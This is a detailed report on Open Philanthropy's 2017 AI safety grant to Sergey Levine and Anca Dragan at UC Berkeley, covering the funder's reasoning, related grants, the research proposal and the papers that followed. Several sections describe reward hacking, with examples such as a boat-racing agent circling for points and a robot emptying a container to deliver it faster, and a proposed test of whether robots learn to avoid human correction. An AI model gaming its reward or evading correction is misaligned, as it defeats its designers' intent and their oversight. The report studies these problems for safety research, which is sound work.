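# Open Philanthropy's grants to Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan at UC Berkeley

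## What Open Philanthropy paid for, and why

In October 2017 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts totaling $1,450,016 to the University of California, Berkeley. The money was for a four-year research project on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, two Berkeley professors who worked on robots, led the project.

Open Philanthropy investigates causes and recommends grants for donors to fund. In 2017 its main donor was Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which lists the same grants in its own public database. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and in its press release on the change it reported having directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

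Both professors were fairly new to the faculty. Dragan ran the InterACT Lab, which studies AI agents that work with and around people. Levine worked on reinforcement learning for robots. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. The rule that calculates the reward is called the reward function, and writing a good one is hard. If an engineer scores a warehouse robot only on parcels moved per hour, the robot can raise its score by throwing the parcels. Researchers call this objective misspecification: the reward function doesn't capture what its designer wants, so a system can score well while behaving badly.

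Berkeley already had a centre for problems of this kind. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. One of its possible topics was inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. That grant was largely for field building, meaning it was intended to increase the number and quality of researchers on the subject. Open Philanthropy expected a centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps move their careers into it. It listed Dragan, but not Levine, among the seven co-investigators and collaborators alongside Russell, so if the 2017 grant drew a new senior person towards the subject, it was more likely Levine.

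### The terms of the grant

According to Open Philanthropy's grant page, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, each professor would spend about 20% of their time on the project, with help from four graduate students. The grant averages about $362,500 a year. Together, the professors' time would equal about 40% of one full-time position, so the students would probably do most of the work.

The Berkeley grant was, if anything, less generous than one Open Philanthropy recommended the same year for Percy Liang, a machine learning professor at Stanford, and three graduate students. The Stanford grant was $1,337,600 over four years, or about $111,000 per student per year. The Berkeley grant came to about $91,000 per student per year, and its project had two professors.

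Levine and Dragan planned to start by studying how misspecified objectives can make robots behave badly, whether subtly or overtly. But Open Philanthropy left them free to change their focus during the four years. This complicates any later audit, because a paper on another safety problem, or a decision to drop robots altogether, would also have been within the terms. The word "gift" fits here, since American universities generally use it for money that comes without contractual deliverables. Open Philanthropy gives no reason for splitting the money in two.

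Open Philanthropy stated three broad goals. It wanted to encourage top researchers to work on AI safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their operators intend), and so build a pipeline for young researchers. It also wanted to support progress on technical problems and to help the field grow. Only the goal of technical progress concerns research results, and it is not tied to a particular problem.

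Open Philanthropy had given almost the same three goals for Liang's grant a few months earlier, and had described that grant as one of a number it planned for top AI researchers. When it funded CHAI, it had also published a forecast, giving a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The page for Levine and Dragan's 2017 grant has no such forecast, so anyone judging whether the grant succeeded has to choose their own standard.

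### Dewey's case for field building

The grant's investigator, the staff member responsible for looking into it, was Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer in charge of potential risks from advanced AI. The public page gives Open Philanthropy's goals but little of the reasoning behind them. The best source for that reasoning is a talk from earlier in 2017, in which Dewey set out the whole program.

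Dewey began with what Open Philanthropy called transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least comparable to that of the Industrial or Agricultural Revolution. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that it would arrive by 2036. He then asked his audience to compare two worlds. In one, transformative AI comes somewhat by surprise, and few people have spent their careers on its long-term consequences. In the other, professionals have studied the subject for years and have had time to criticise one another's work. Dewey thought good outcomes were much more likely in the second world, and the plan was to bring it about by making the relevant fields larger and better.

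Growing the fields appealed partly for a practical reason: a funder can count researchers, but it cannot repeat history to see which grants changed the long-run course of civilisation. Dewey wanted to track the fields' growth to learn which kinds of support made a difference, though he admitted that field growth was "not a sure thing" as a strategy. The number of researchers can also rise without the funder's help, because the subject has become fashionable or AI companies have started hiring. A higher number is also little evidence that the new researchers are working on anything useful.

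Dewey explained the choice to fund academics by dividing the risks from advanced AI into two kinds. Strategic risks come from how governments, companies and other powerful actors respond to advanced AI, for instance by racing one another to build it. Dewey acknowledged that Open Philanthropy did not know how to build a field around these risks, since no academic discipline already contained the people it needed. Misalignment risks come from AI systems that do not reliably do what their operators want. University departments of AI and machine learning already had people with the right skills to work on these, but they lacked professors who could host students, students who wanted to work on the problems, and workshops where the two could meet. Each is hard to get without the others, and Dewey thought philanthropic money could help directly.

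Dewey also described the usual form of an academic grant, which pays for part of a professor's time and much of the time of several students. The 2017 grant took this form, funding two professors and four students for them to host. Dewey was also hopeful about a fellowship paid directly to PhD students, because he expected much of the best research to come from people who had started on these problems early. Open Philanthropy created such a fellowship. As of May 2019, Good Ventures' *Grants Database* listed $2,325,000 for that year's class of fellows, well above the four-year total for Levine and Dragan.

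After talking with research groups, companies and academics, Dewey and his colleagues had settled on two priorities for technical work, reward learning and reliability. It is comparatively easy to give an AI system a measurable goal, such as the amount of money in a bank account, but most of what people care about cannot be measured that way. Researchers in reward learning would therefore have to build systems that learn a task by interacting with people, refine their understanding of the goal as they go, and act cautiously when they are unsure and a mistake would be serious. Reliability matters because developers train a system in a small subset of the situations it will later encounter, and they need to know that it will not behave very differently in the rest. Dewey illustrated this with an image of a panda, altered to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Objective misspecification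 belongs mainly under reward learning, since a system that can learn what people want depends less on the designer getting the reward function right the first time.

Dewey did not think an open call for proposals would find the right projects. He said the funder's interests were a little unusual and a little difficult to communicate, so staff spent time with professors and students working out which projects were worth doing. Open Philanthropy sometimes paid researchers to take part in these discussions. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant* records that Liang received $25,000 in March 2017 to take part in the investigation. The large grant followed in May. Open Philanthropy mentions no such planning grant on its page for Levine and Dragan.

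This way of working probably helps a funder whose idea of the problem differs from that of the people it wants to hire. It also makes the funder's decisions hard for outsiders to check, because much of the evidence is private conversations. Dewey reported that finding common ground with AI researchers had been easier than he expected, and that academics at a workshop the funder held for grantees and potential grantees quickly took to the alignment problem. That is encouraging, but people hoping for a grant have some reason to show interest in what the funder cares about.

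Researchers disagreed about how hard alignment is. Some had told Open Philanthropy that the problems would more or less be solved in the course of making AI useful, others that many of them were open and nobody knew where to start. Dewey reasoned that if the worst case was a flourishing field and an easier problem than expected, "that seems pretty good". This was too optimistic, because the field could also grow and spend years on questions that turn out not to matter. Funding professors who are free to choose their topics carries that risk.

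Open Philanthropy had come to think that it could make the most difference if advanced AI arrived soon, and a major test for its grants was whether the work would be useful if human-level AI came within about twenty years. Dewey thought academic grants passed this test, even though building an academic field sounds like a project for decades. PhD students in machine learning already have most of the necessary skills, so he thought getting them to work on alignment at once was among the best ways to have experts ready on a short schedule. The dates partly support his view. A four-year project that began in late 2017 would finish in late 2021, leaving its students about fifteen years to work before 2036. The case would have been far weaker if he had been planning for advanced AI within five years, because a student might spend most of that time getting a degree.

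### The grant's share of the 2017 budget

Open Philanthropy put much larger sums into AI that year. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* about $40 million in grants on potential risks from advanced AI. OpenAI received $30 million of this. Another $6.5 million went to three grants for technical safety research: to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that does mathematical work on AI risk; to Liang's laboratory; and to "Berkeley AI Research".

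Berkeley AI Research is a large group of laboratories at the university, so the name alone does not show which grant Karnofsky meant, but the amounts show that it was the one to Levine and Dragan. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* lists MIRI's grant as $3,750,000, and its *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* confirms the $1,337,600 for Stanford. Adding the $1,450,016 for Levine and Dragan gives $6,537,616, which rounds to $6.5 million. The total rounds that way only if the Berkeley grant is between roughly $1.36 million and $1.46 million.

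The 2017 grant was a little under 4% of the year's spending on AI risk, and about a twentieth of what OpenAI received. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a larger academic grant that year, $2.4 million over four years for Yoshua Bengio and other professors in Montreal. For a programme that meant to fund several well-regarded laboratories, $1.45 million was an ordinary amount. Karnofsky wrote in the same review that the funder expected most of its grants to take several years to have any noticeable effect, if they had one at all.

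### Later payments, and the question of a renewal

Later support went only to Dragan's laboratory. Open Philanthropy recommended $35,000 for a retreat where her group would discuss potential risks from advanced AI. The money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university laboratories. The grant has no public date, but Open Philanthropy describes it as following support from November 2022. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy gave the university $775,000 for the laboratory. In *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*, its record of that gift, it also mentions a "recent" grant to BERI for the same laboratory. That grant was for $59,400, and Open Philanthropy describes the Berkeley gift as recent there too, so the two were close together.

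| Date | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | $1,450,016 | UC Berkeley | Levine and Dragan's four-year project |
| After November 2022 | $35,000 | BERI | Retreat for Dragan's laboratory group |
| About early 2025 | $59,400 | BERI | InterACT Lab |
| February 2025 | $775,000 | UC Berkeley | InterACT Lab |

The three later payments add up to $869,400.

Several other Berkeley grants have similar titles but went to other researchers. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* was for Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, who studied generative models, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* was for Jacob Steinhardt, whose students would work on robustness and value learning, among other things. Both are easy to mistake for renewals of the 2017 "AI Safety Research" grant, because Open Philanthropy often adds a year to a title when it funds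 the same work again. Open Philanthropy also names Dewey as the investigator of Steinhardt's grant. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* later funded computing for Steinhardt's laboratory.

Grants to CHAI can also be confused with those to Levine and Dragan. Good Ventures lists a small supplement to CHAI as *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* and a large renewal as *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Open Philanthropy also supported BERI's work with the centre in late 2019.

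| Date | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | UC Berkeley | Launch of CHAI, five years |
| November 2018 | $1,145,000 | UC Berkeley | Abbeel and Tamar, three years |
| November 2019 | $200,000 | UC Berkeley | CHAI, two years |
| About November 2019 | $705,000 | BERI | Work with CHAI, two years |
| December 2019 | $1,111,000 | UC Berkeley | Steinhardt, three years |
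| January 2021 | $11,955,246 | UC Berkeley | CHAI renewal, five years (amount updated in April 2024) |
| May 2025 | $2,587,634 | UC Berkeley | Computing for Steinhardt's laboratory, three years |

The three grants made directly to CHAI total about $17.7 million, twelve times the 2017 grant. Dragan was one of the centre's co-investigators, so some of that money may have supported her students in the same years.

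The public record shows no 2019 renewal for Levine and Dragan. Good Ventures lists no AI safety grants to Berkeley for April to June 2019, and only Steinhardt's for December 2019 and January 2020. For about October and November, Open Philanthropy lists the two CHAI items and nothing for the pair. These lists don't cover every month of the year, but a renewal in 2019 would have been strange anyway, because the original four-year grant had two years left. The natural time to renew it was late 2021. Open Philanthropy's list of its 25 latest grants to Berkeley goes back to about the start of 2021 and contains no joint grant to the two professors. Open Philanthropy did follow its 2017 support for Liang's project with a second grant of $1,500,000 over three years.

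## What Levine and Dragan proposed to find out

In *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, the project narrative that Open Philanthropy published with the grant, Levine and Dragan traced objective misspecification to the usual way of building AI systems that act in the real world. Engineers write down an objective, and the system searches for whatever behaviour scores best on it.

Their central argument was that the number of ways to misread or abuse a simple reward function grows exponentially as the environment becomes more complex. If that is right, experiments in simple settings will miss most of the problem. Levine and Dragan therefore proposed to look for it with real robots, in settings complex enough for it to appear.

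They called the argument plausible and gave no derivation, but a rough count shows what they may have had in mind. Suppose a reward function covers only whether a cup reaches the table, and the room contains ten other things that can each end up right or wrong, such as a vase that might break. Then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different outcomes earn the same reward, and everything is right in only one of them. With twenty such things, there are over a million outcomes. This count doesn't measure how often a robot will do damage, because breaking a vase rarely helps to deliver a cup and so rarely leads to a higher reward. The worrying cases are those where the bad outcome is also easier to reach.

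*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) similarly predicted that reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend, would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. In a well-known case, an AI player in a boat-racing video game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that the same reward function would probably not have produced the circling on a course without the lagoon. They conclude that one cannot judge a reward function apart from its environment. This supports Levine and Dragan's view that surroundings are important, and also shows that the surroundings need not be physical.

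### The four research questions

Levine and Dragan were interested in lifelong learning, where a robot goes on learning from its own experience while it works. They asked:

1. How far can current and near-future algorithms abuse or misread simple handwritten instructions when a robot keeps learning in the real world?
2. What problems appear that AI safety researchers have not yet identified?
3. How well do existing remedies work, and what new ones would help people to oversee such robots?
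4. How visible are the problems, and are there simple signs by which people could detect them?

Experiments could measure how large the problem is and how well the remedies work. The question about unidentified problems is much looser, since almost any surprise would count as an answer.

### Reward hacking on real robots

Levine and Dragan planned to begin with robot arms and mobile robots doing jobs such as setting a table, cleaning or delivering objects. In controlled experiments, they would deliberately set tasks where the reward function was likely to be wrong. Later they would let robots run continuously in the real world, possibly around people, and observe what happened.

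They gave two examples of a controlled experiment. In one, a robot has to grasp a fragile object, but a reward for holding the object gives it no reason to be gentle. In the other, a mobile robot has to deliver a container of liquid, and emptying the container first makes the delivery easier but useless.

To illustrate the liquid example with invented numbers, suppose that delivering the container earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. Carrying the container full requires a slow, careful route of 8 steps. Emptying it and then delivering it takes 5 steps in all.

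| Plan | Steps | Score as written | Score with a spill penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it full | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Empty it first | 5 | 5 | −1 |

The robot empties the container, because 5 is more than 2. Any spill penalty above 3 reverses the choice. But the designer has to anticipate spilling and describe it well. If the penalty applies only to liquid on the floor, a robot that passes a sink can avoid it by pouring the liquid in there. Learning the reward function from examples doesn't remove the difficulty either. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, every source of robot rewards can omit relevant conditions or introduce errors that a robot can exploit.

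Levine and Dragan also wanted to study habits that robots pick up from their training data. Levine had already seen one at Google, where he, Pastor and colleagues used between 6 and 14 robot arms to make over 800,000 attempts at picking household and office objects out of bins (*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, 2016). According to the proposal, the resulting robot overwhelmingly preferred rubber erasers because it had found a good way to grip them early on.

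Such a habit could easily arise from the way the arms were trained. They made about half of their attempts at random. For the rest, they used a neural network that predicted which movements would end in a successful grasp, and the team retrained this network four times on all the attempts so far. Picking up any object counted as a success. If early attempts with erasers went well, the network would steer the arms towards erasers, and the next version would then learn from even more attempts with erasers.

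The 2016 paper does not mention the erasers, so the anecdote rests on the proposal. Levine and colleagues recognised that a robot which puts each object back can keep picking the easy ones, so they ran a separate test in which it had to clear the bin. It failed on 17.5% of its first 30 attempts in that test, compared with 20% when it could put objects back, so it could evidently grasp other things. Levine and Dragan treated the eraser habit as a bias in the data, but it could equally be called a fault in the objective, because if the goal was a robot that could handle a variety of objects, repeated grasps of erasers should have earned less credit than the first.

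### How robots respond to correction

A robot that loses reward whenever someone stops it might learn to avoid being stopped. AI safety researchers had argued this mostly in theory. Levine and Dragan proposed to test it by having people physically stop a robot that was pursuing a fixed reward, or guide it through the task correctly. They wanted to know whether the robot would learn to avoid correction, how long that would take, how people could recognise it, and whether the same behaviour would work on different people.

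They would also watch what untrained people do when a robot goes wrong. People might speak to it, gesture or push its arm. The robot would not respond to most of this at first, but the observations would help the researchers design controls that suit people's natural reactions. This seems to me one of the more useful parts of the plan, since a robot in a home needs controls that work for people who have never read its manual.

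*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a thesis that Dragan co-supervised, showed mathematically that a robot unsure of a person's goals has a reason to let that person overrule it, provided the person chooses reasonably well. The thesis gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. A robot that treats its written reward as certainly correct has no such reason to defer, so the proposed experiment, with its fixed reward, would have tested an unfavourable case.

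### The remedies

Levine and Dragan planned to test several remedies on real robots. One was to have the robot estimate how uncertain its predictions are. A robot that had only carried sealed boxes could then slow down or ask for help when it encountered an open container.

Another was inverse reinforcement learning, together with other ways of learning from people's behaviour. Suppose the robot watches someone carry the full container for 8 steps when emptying it would have taken 5. The person has given up 3 points, which suggests that they consider a spill worse than losing 3 points. The robot can't infer whether they consider it as bad as losing 4 points or 20, because they would take the same walk either way. The inference is also wrong if the person never thought of emptying the container.

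They also wanted to make the robot's decisions easier to inspect. Before moving, a robot that plans by predicting the results of its actions could show its user that the container would arrive empty.

Dragan had just co-authored a paper on a related idea. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat its written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. The grant proposal lists the paper among Dragan's earlier work, so it was not a product of the grant.

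The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the setting they have in mind. It takes the probability that a designer writes a particular reward function to be proportional to exp(β × V), where V is how good the resulting behaviour is in that setting by the designer's true standards, and β is the designer's assumed competence. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from the reward function the designer wrote, how likely each possible true reward function is.

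Suppose the designer of the delivery robot was thinking only of sealed boxes. Nothing can spill from a sealed box, so a reward function with a spill penalty of 20 would produce the same behaviour as one with a penalty of 0. The designer's failure to mention spills is therefore no evidence for either penalty, and if the two were equally likely beforehand, they still are. When the robot meets an open container, emptying it is worth 5 − 10 = −5 on average and carrying it full is worth 2, so the robot keeps it full without being told to.

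The result is very different if the designer did have open containers in mind. If the true penalty for a spill is 20, leaving it out would have produced an outcome worth −15, while including it would have produced one worth 2. If those are the only two options and β is 1, the formula gives such a mistake a probability of about 1 in 24 million, so the robot would conclude that spills are harmless. Inverse reward design therefore helps with situations the designer never considered, but can make things worse when the designer considered a situation and got it wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their model of designers' errors was simple, and planned to study systematic mistakes.

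They also had the robot sample possible rewards and choose the plan that does best in the worst case. The delivery example has so far used the average, which turns all the possible rewards into a single one, so the robot's uncertainty no longer affects its choice. In the worst case, emptying the container is worth 5 − 20 = −15, which is still less than the 2 for carrying it full, so the choice is the same. The two rules disagree when the bad possibility is unlikely. If there were only a 1 in 10 chance that the penalty for a spill was 20, the average penalty would be 2. Emptying would then be worth 5 − 2 = 3 on average, and a robot using averages would pour the liquid out. A robot planning for the worst case would still carry it full, as long as the rewards it sampled included one with the high penalty.

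Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid. The designer's map had dirt, grass and a target, and the test map also had lava. Robots using inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. All the methods struggled more when software first sorted each square into one of the familiar terrain types. A robot that took the reward literally could then head for lava that the software had mistaken for the target. For inverse reward design, the sorting made it harder to find a reward function, defined on the raw sensor readings, that matched the behaviour the designer had asked for. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer called the tests toy problems and asked for one in the real world.

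A robot that plans for the worst also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold in the researchers' example. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a team tried this with a robot arm holding a knife in a kitchen with a cat and a stove. The original instructions did not fully specify one concern. After ten questions, the team's method chose movements that kept the arm away from both the cat and the stove and pointed the knife away from the cat. The method learned offline from simulated movements, and the physical arm carried out only the ones that scored best.

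### Why real robots?

There was a good case for training on physical robots instead of in simulation. Simulators contain errors that a learning system can exploit. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a small walking robot that could not reproduce a behaviour that had earned a high reward in simulation. Training on the robot itself avoids this problem, and it was fairly unusual in 2017. *RoboReward* (2026) describes most early research on reinforcement learning for robots as training in simulation.

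But real robots are slow and they break. Levine (2016), in *Deep Learning for Robots*, wrote that the grasping experiment took about 3,000 robot-hours, and the walking robot gradually wore holes in its feet. Levine told the AI company Imbue (2023) that a robot left to learn by trial and error in a home would probably break a window and then the dishes. Researchers have to simplify the setting to protect the robot and everything around it, which is a problem for an argument that depends on complexity. A bin of real office supplies isn't very complex. The open-ended studies would have come closer to the complexity the argument required, and Levine and Dragan expected to do those later in the project, after smaller pilots.

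Levine and Dragan hoped to learn from present-day robots about the early signs of problems that a superintelligent system might cause. Some problems, however, may not appear until systems become more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained simulated agents on nine flawed reward functions and varied the size of the agents' neural networks. In five cases performance on the true objective fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size. In a traffic simulation, smaller networks let a car merge onto a highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the average speed high but left its passengers stuck. Tests of only the smaller networks would have missed the problem. Problems found in a laboratory robot are therefore a useful warning, but finding none is weak evidence that more capable systems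 will behave well.

Levine and Dragan's partial answer to this was that the ways of formulating and conducting safety experiments would carry over even if future AI systems were very different. I find this fairly convincing. A researcher can train almost any system on a flawed reward and then judge it by a better measure, as Pan and colleagues did. In *CriticHack* (2026), a team did the same when they trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, using rewards from AI models that judge images. The arm succeeded more often, but it also acted on the wrong object more often. With one of the reward models, these failures were 9.2 percentage points more common than after training on the true measure of success. The team also ran trials on a physical arm. Their experiment is close to the first of Levine and Dragan's questions, though other researchers could easily have arrived at the same design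 without them.

They were less accurate about timing. In 2017 they expected robots that learn continuously to appear in the real world soon. In the abstract of his 2026 talk *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, Levine wrote that most robotic learning systems still rely mainly on human-supervised demonstrations, and he placed lifelong improvement in the future.

### What could be checked

The proposal's commitments are definite enough to check, but they include no numerical milestones. Levine and Dragan did not state how many robots they would use, how long the robots would run, how many people would take part or how large an improvement would count as success. They set only one loose deadline for their own work, expecting to build "substantially more complex capabilities" in the first year.

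| Commitment | What would count as keeping it |
|---|---|
| Build several robots that keep learning | Robots improving over long periods, on harder tasks than the pushing and obstacle avoidance the laboratories could already do |
| Develop protocols for studying flawed rewards | A procedure that another laboratory could follow |
| Run open-ended studies | Results from robots operating continuously in the real world |
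| Study human correction | Experiments with stopping and guiding a robot, and observations of untrained users |
| Test remedies | Trials on physical robots, with human users for inverse reinforcement learning and the more transparent methods |

The fragile object and the container of liquid are not in the table because Levine and Dragan offered them only as examples of what the experiments might include.

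## The research that followed, and what can be traced to the grant

Open Philanthropy's page for the 2017 grant lists no resulting papers. The best public evidence of what the grant funded is therefore the acknowledgements in research papers, where scientists usually thank their funders, but these link very little research to the grant.

The work falls into three groups: work that names Open Philanthropy, joint papers by Levine and Dragan that address the proposal's questions but don't name Open Philanthropy, and other work from the two laboratories. Only one item clearly belongs in the first group, a doctoral thesis that came out after the grant period. In *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023), Levine's student Michael Janner thanks Open Philanthropy for supporting his research. Levine had advised Janner for five years, so Janner started early enough for the grant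 to have paid him. Dragan sat on his thesis committee. But Janner does not say how the money reached him, and his wording fits one of Open Philanthropy's PhD fellowships at least as well as a grant to his professor.

Even a paper that thanked Open Philanthropy by name would not necessarily be a product of the 2017 grant, because the money could also have come through CHAI or Steinhardt's grant. Dragan was still a co-principal investigator at CHAI, according to *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), and the centre planned to spend its $200,000 supplement from Open Philanthropy on research by graduate students and postdocs. Steinhardt was also on Janner's committee.

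Three joint papers, all with Berkeley PhD student Siddharth Reddy as first author, are close in subject to the proposal. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes training an assistant to help a person without being told their goal. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) explains people's errors by their mistaken beliefs about how the world works. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses people's judgments of imagined behaviour. None of the three mentions Open Philanthropy, and neither does *AvE* (2020), a paper on assisting people that Dragan wrote without Levine.

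| Work | Funders named |
|---|---|
| *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* | Open Philanthropy |
| Reddy and colleagues on shared autonomy | Berkeley fellowship for first-year PhD students, Berkeley DeepDrive, Amazon (computing), National Science Foundation, Air Force Office of Scientific Research |
| Reddy and colleagues on mistaken beliefs | The same five |
| Reddy and colleagues on imagined behaviour | NVIDIA fellowship |
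| *AvE* | Microsoft (computing), Berkeley AI Research, Office of Naval Research, National Science Foundation |

The grant may have supported the three joint papers even though they don't name Open Philanthropy. All three describe the listed support as partial, and the grant may have paid for some of the professors' time without being mentioned. Still, the acknowledgments in the two 2018 papers include even Amazon, for donated computing, so it would be odd to leave out a funder that had just given the professors $1.45 million. The paper on shared autonomy also came out in February 2018, only four months after the grant, with two user studies already complete. The grantees wrote all three papers during the grant period, on related questions, but nothing public shows that the grant paid for them.

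CHAI's own accounts make attribution even harder. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) lists the paper on mistaken beliefs among CHAI's outputs, although the paper's acknowledgements mention neither CHAI nor Open Philanthropy. A donor who credited each grant with everything its recipients published would count that paper twice.

### Helping a person whose goal is hidden

In shared autonomy, a person and a machine control the same device. Reddy and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Only the player can see the flags. The assistant receives the craft's position and movement along with the player's key presses, and has to learn from practice what those presses imply about the landing site.

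The assistant received penalties for speed and tilt, a large penalty for crashing, and a large reward for landing in the right place. It learned to estimate the total future reward it could expect after each possible action. It then chose the action most like the player's from those that were good enough, rather than simply taking the best one, because people steer badly when a machine keeps ignoring them.

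A setting called α, between 0 and 1, determines which actions are good enough. The method first shifts the values so that the worst action is worth 0. An action is good enough if its shifted value is at least (1 − α) times that of the best action. Suppose the best action is then worth 10 and the player's choice is worth 5. With α = 0.6 the threshold is 4, so the player's choice stands. With α = 0.2 the threshold is 8, so the assistant overrides the player.

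Reddy and colleagues first tried this with simulated players. One that was slow to change keys landed successfully 15% of the time alone and 28.7% with the assistant, while its crash rate fell from 75% to 18.6%. The assistant succeeded only 2.6% of the time when flying alone, since it had no information about where to land. Then 12 people played 30 rounds with help and 30 without. Each of them landed successfully more often and crashed less often with help. But leaving them some control led to more crashes than when the assistant flew by itself.

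Four people also flew a real drone. They had to land it on a pad with its camera facing an object that the experimenters had picked but not identified to the assistant. People did much better with help, though Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because the group was so small. The drone test also used less of the method than the game did. α was 1 whenever the person pressed a key, so the drone obeyed exactly, and 0 the rest of the time, so the assistant took over. In practice, people rotated the drone towards the object and then let the assistant land it.

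This is the only one of the three joint papers with a physical robot. Levine and Dragan had planned to test whether a robot learns to avoid correction, but this paper does not test that. The person's commands contained information that the assistant needed to earn its reward, so it had an incentive to pay attention to them.

Other researchers have since improved on the 2018 method. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, objected that someone has to tune α by hand for each task. They either capped the number of times the assistant could intervene or penalized each intervention, and reported better scores with fewer interventions in tests with simulated users. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, still used the 2018 method as a standard baseline. Their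 system estimates the probability of every goal the person might have and uses all of these probabilities to decide how much to help. They prove, under certain assumptions, that help should decrease when the goal is unclear and increase when the surroundings leave less room for error. Their system had success rates 6.3% higher than existing methods and paths 41% more efficient.

### When people misunderstand the world

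Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a person acts almost as well as possible, apart from random slips or a few known biases. If a Lunar Lander player brakes too late because they think the craft falls more slowly than it does, a method that makes this assumption might conclude that the player likes hard landings. Reddy and colleagues proposed instead that the player may be acting sensibly on a wrong idea of the physics.

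Their method starts with tasks whose goals are known. For a possible set of physical rules, it calculates the value, Q, that each action would have if those rules were true. It then assumes that the person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), and looks for the rules that make the person's actual choices most likely.

For example, suppose two actions are worth 2 and 0 under one candidate set of rules. The formula gives the first action a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%. If the real physics reverses the two values, the first action's probability falls to about 12%. The first action is therefore about seven times as likely under the candidate rules as under the real physics.

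Reddy and colleagues used nine landing sites because one would not be enough to infer a player's beliefs about the physics. If a person only ever flew to one site, everything they did could be explained by a belief that every action leads straight there. Once the method has estimated what a player believes, it can help by predicting where the player expects a key press to take the craft, then firing whichever thruster will actually take it there.

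In a study with 12 people, the inferred physics ran more slowly than the real game, and people seemed to underestimate gravity. With help, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. They also switched actions faster, at 84 a minute instead of 18. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "I didn't crash" rose from 1.17 to only 3.00, so the game remained hard.

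Reddy and colleagues tested assistance with human users, but they used simulated users on a small grid to test whether their method could infer what people want. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards from these users, who had mistaken beliefs, and accounting for those beliefs largely corrected the problem. This is a real contribution to one of the proposal's remedies, but Levine and Dragan had promised to test that remedy on physical robots with human users. The method also described the player's beliefs with at most seven numbers in the continuous tasks, and a household robot would probably need many more.

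### ReQueST: asking about imagined behaviour

The joint paper closest to the proposal's main subject deals directly with reward hacking. A robot that learns about danger only from experience has to get into danger first. Reddy, then an intern at the AI company DeepMind, developed a way to avoid this with Levine, Dragan and two DeepMind researchers. Their system, ReQueST, generates behaviour for a person to judge before any robot carries it out.

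1. It builds a generative model, which can produce plausible situations and predict what each action will lead to. In the original experiments, the data for this came mostly from acting at random.
2. It uses the model to invent sequences of behaviour to ask about.
3. The user labels each moment as good, neutral or unsafe, and the system trains a reward model on the labels. It then returns to inventing questions, until the user is satisfied.
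4. A planner uses the two models to control the agent. It imagines possible sequences of actions, takes the first action of the one with the highest predicted reward, and plans again.

ReQueST uses four kinds of question. The reward model is a group of neural networks, and the first kind shows the user behaviour on which they disagree. The second shows behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which reveals reward hacking if the user dislikes it. The third shows behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which supplies examples of danger that ordinary behaviour might never produce. The fourth shows behaviour unlike anything the user has already labelled. In each case, the system maximises J + λ log p, where J measures how well a sequence of behaviour serves the question's purpose, p is the sequence's probability under the generative model, and λ sets how much realism counts.

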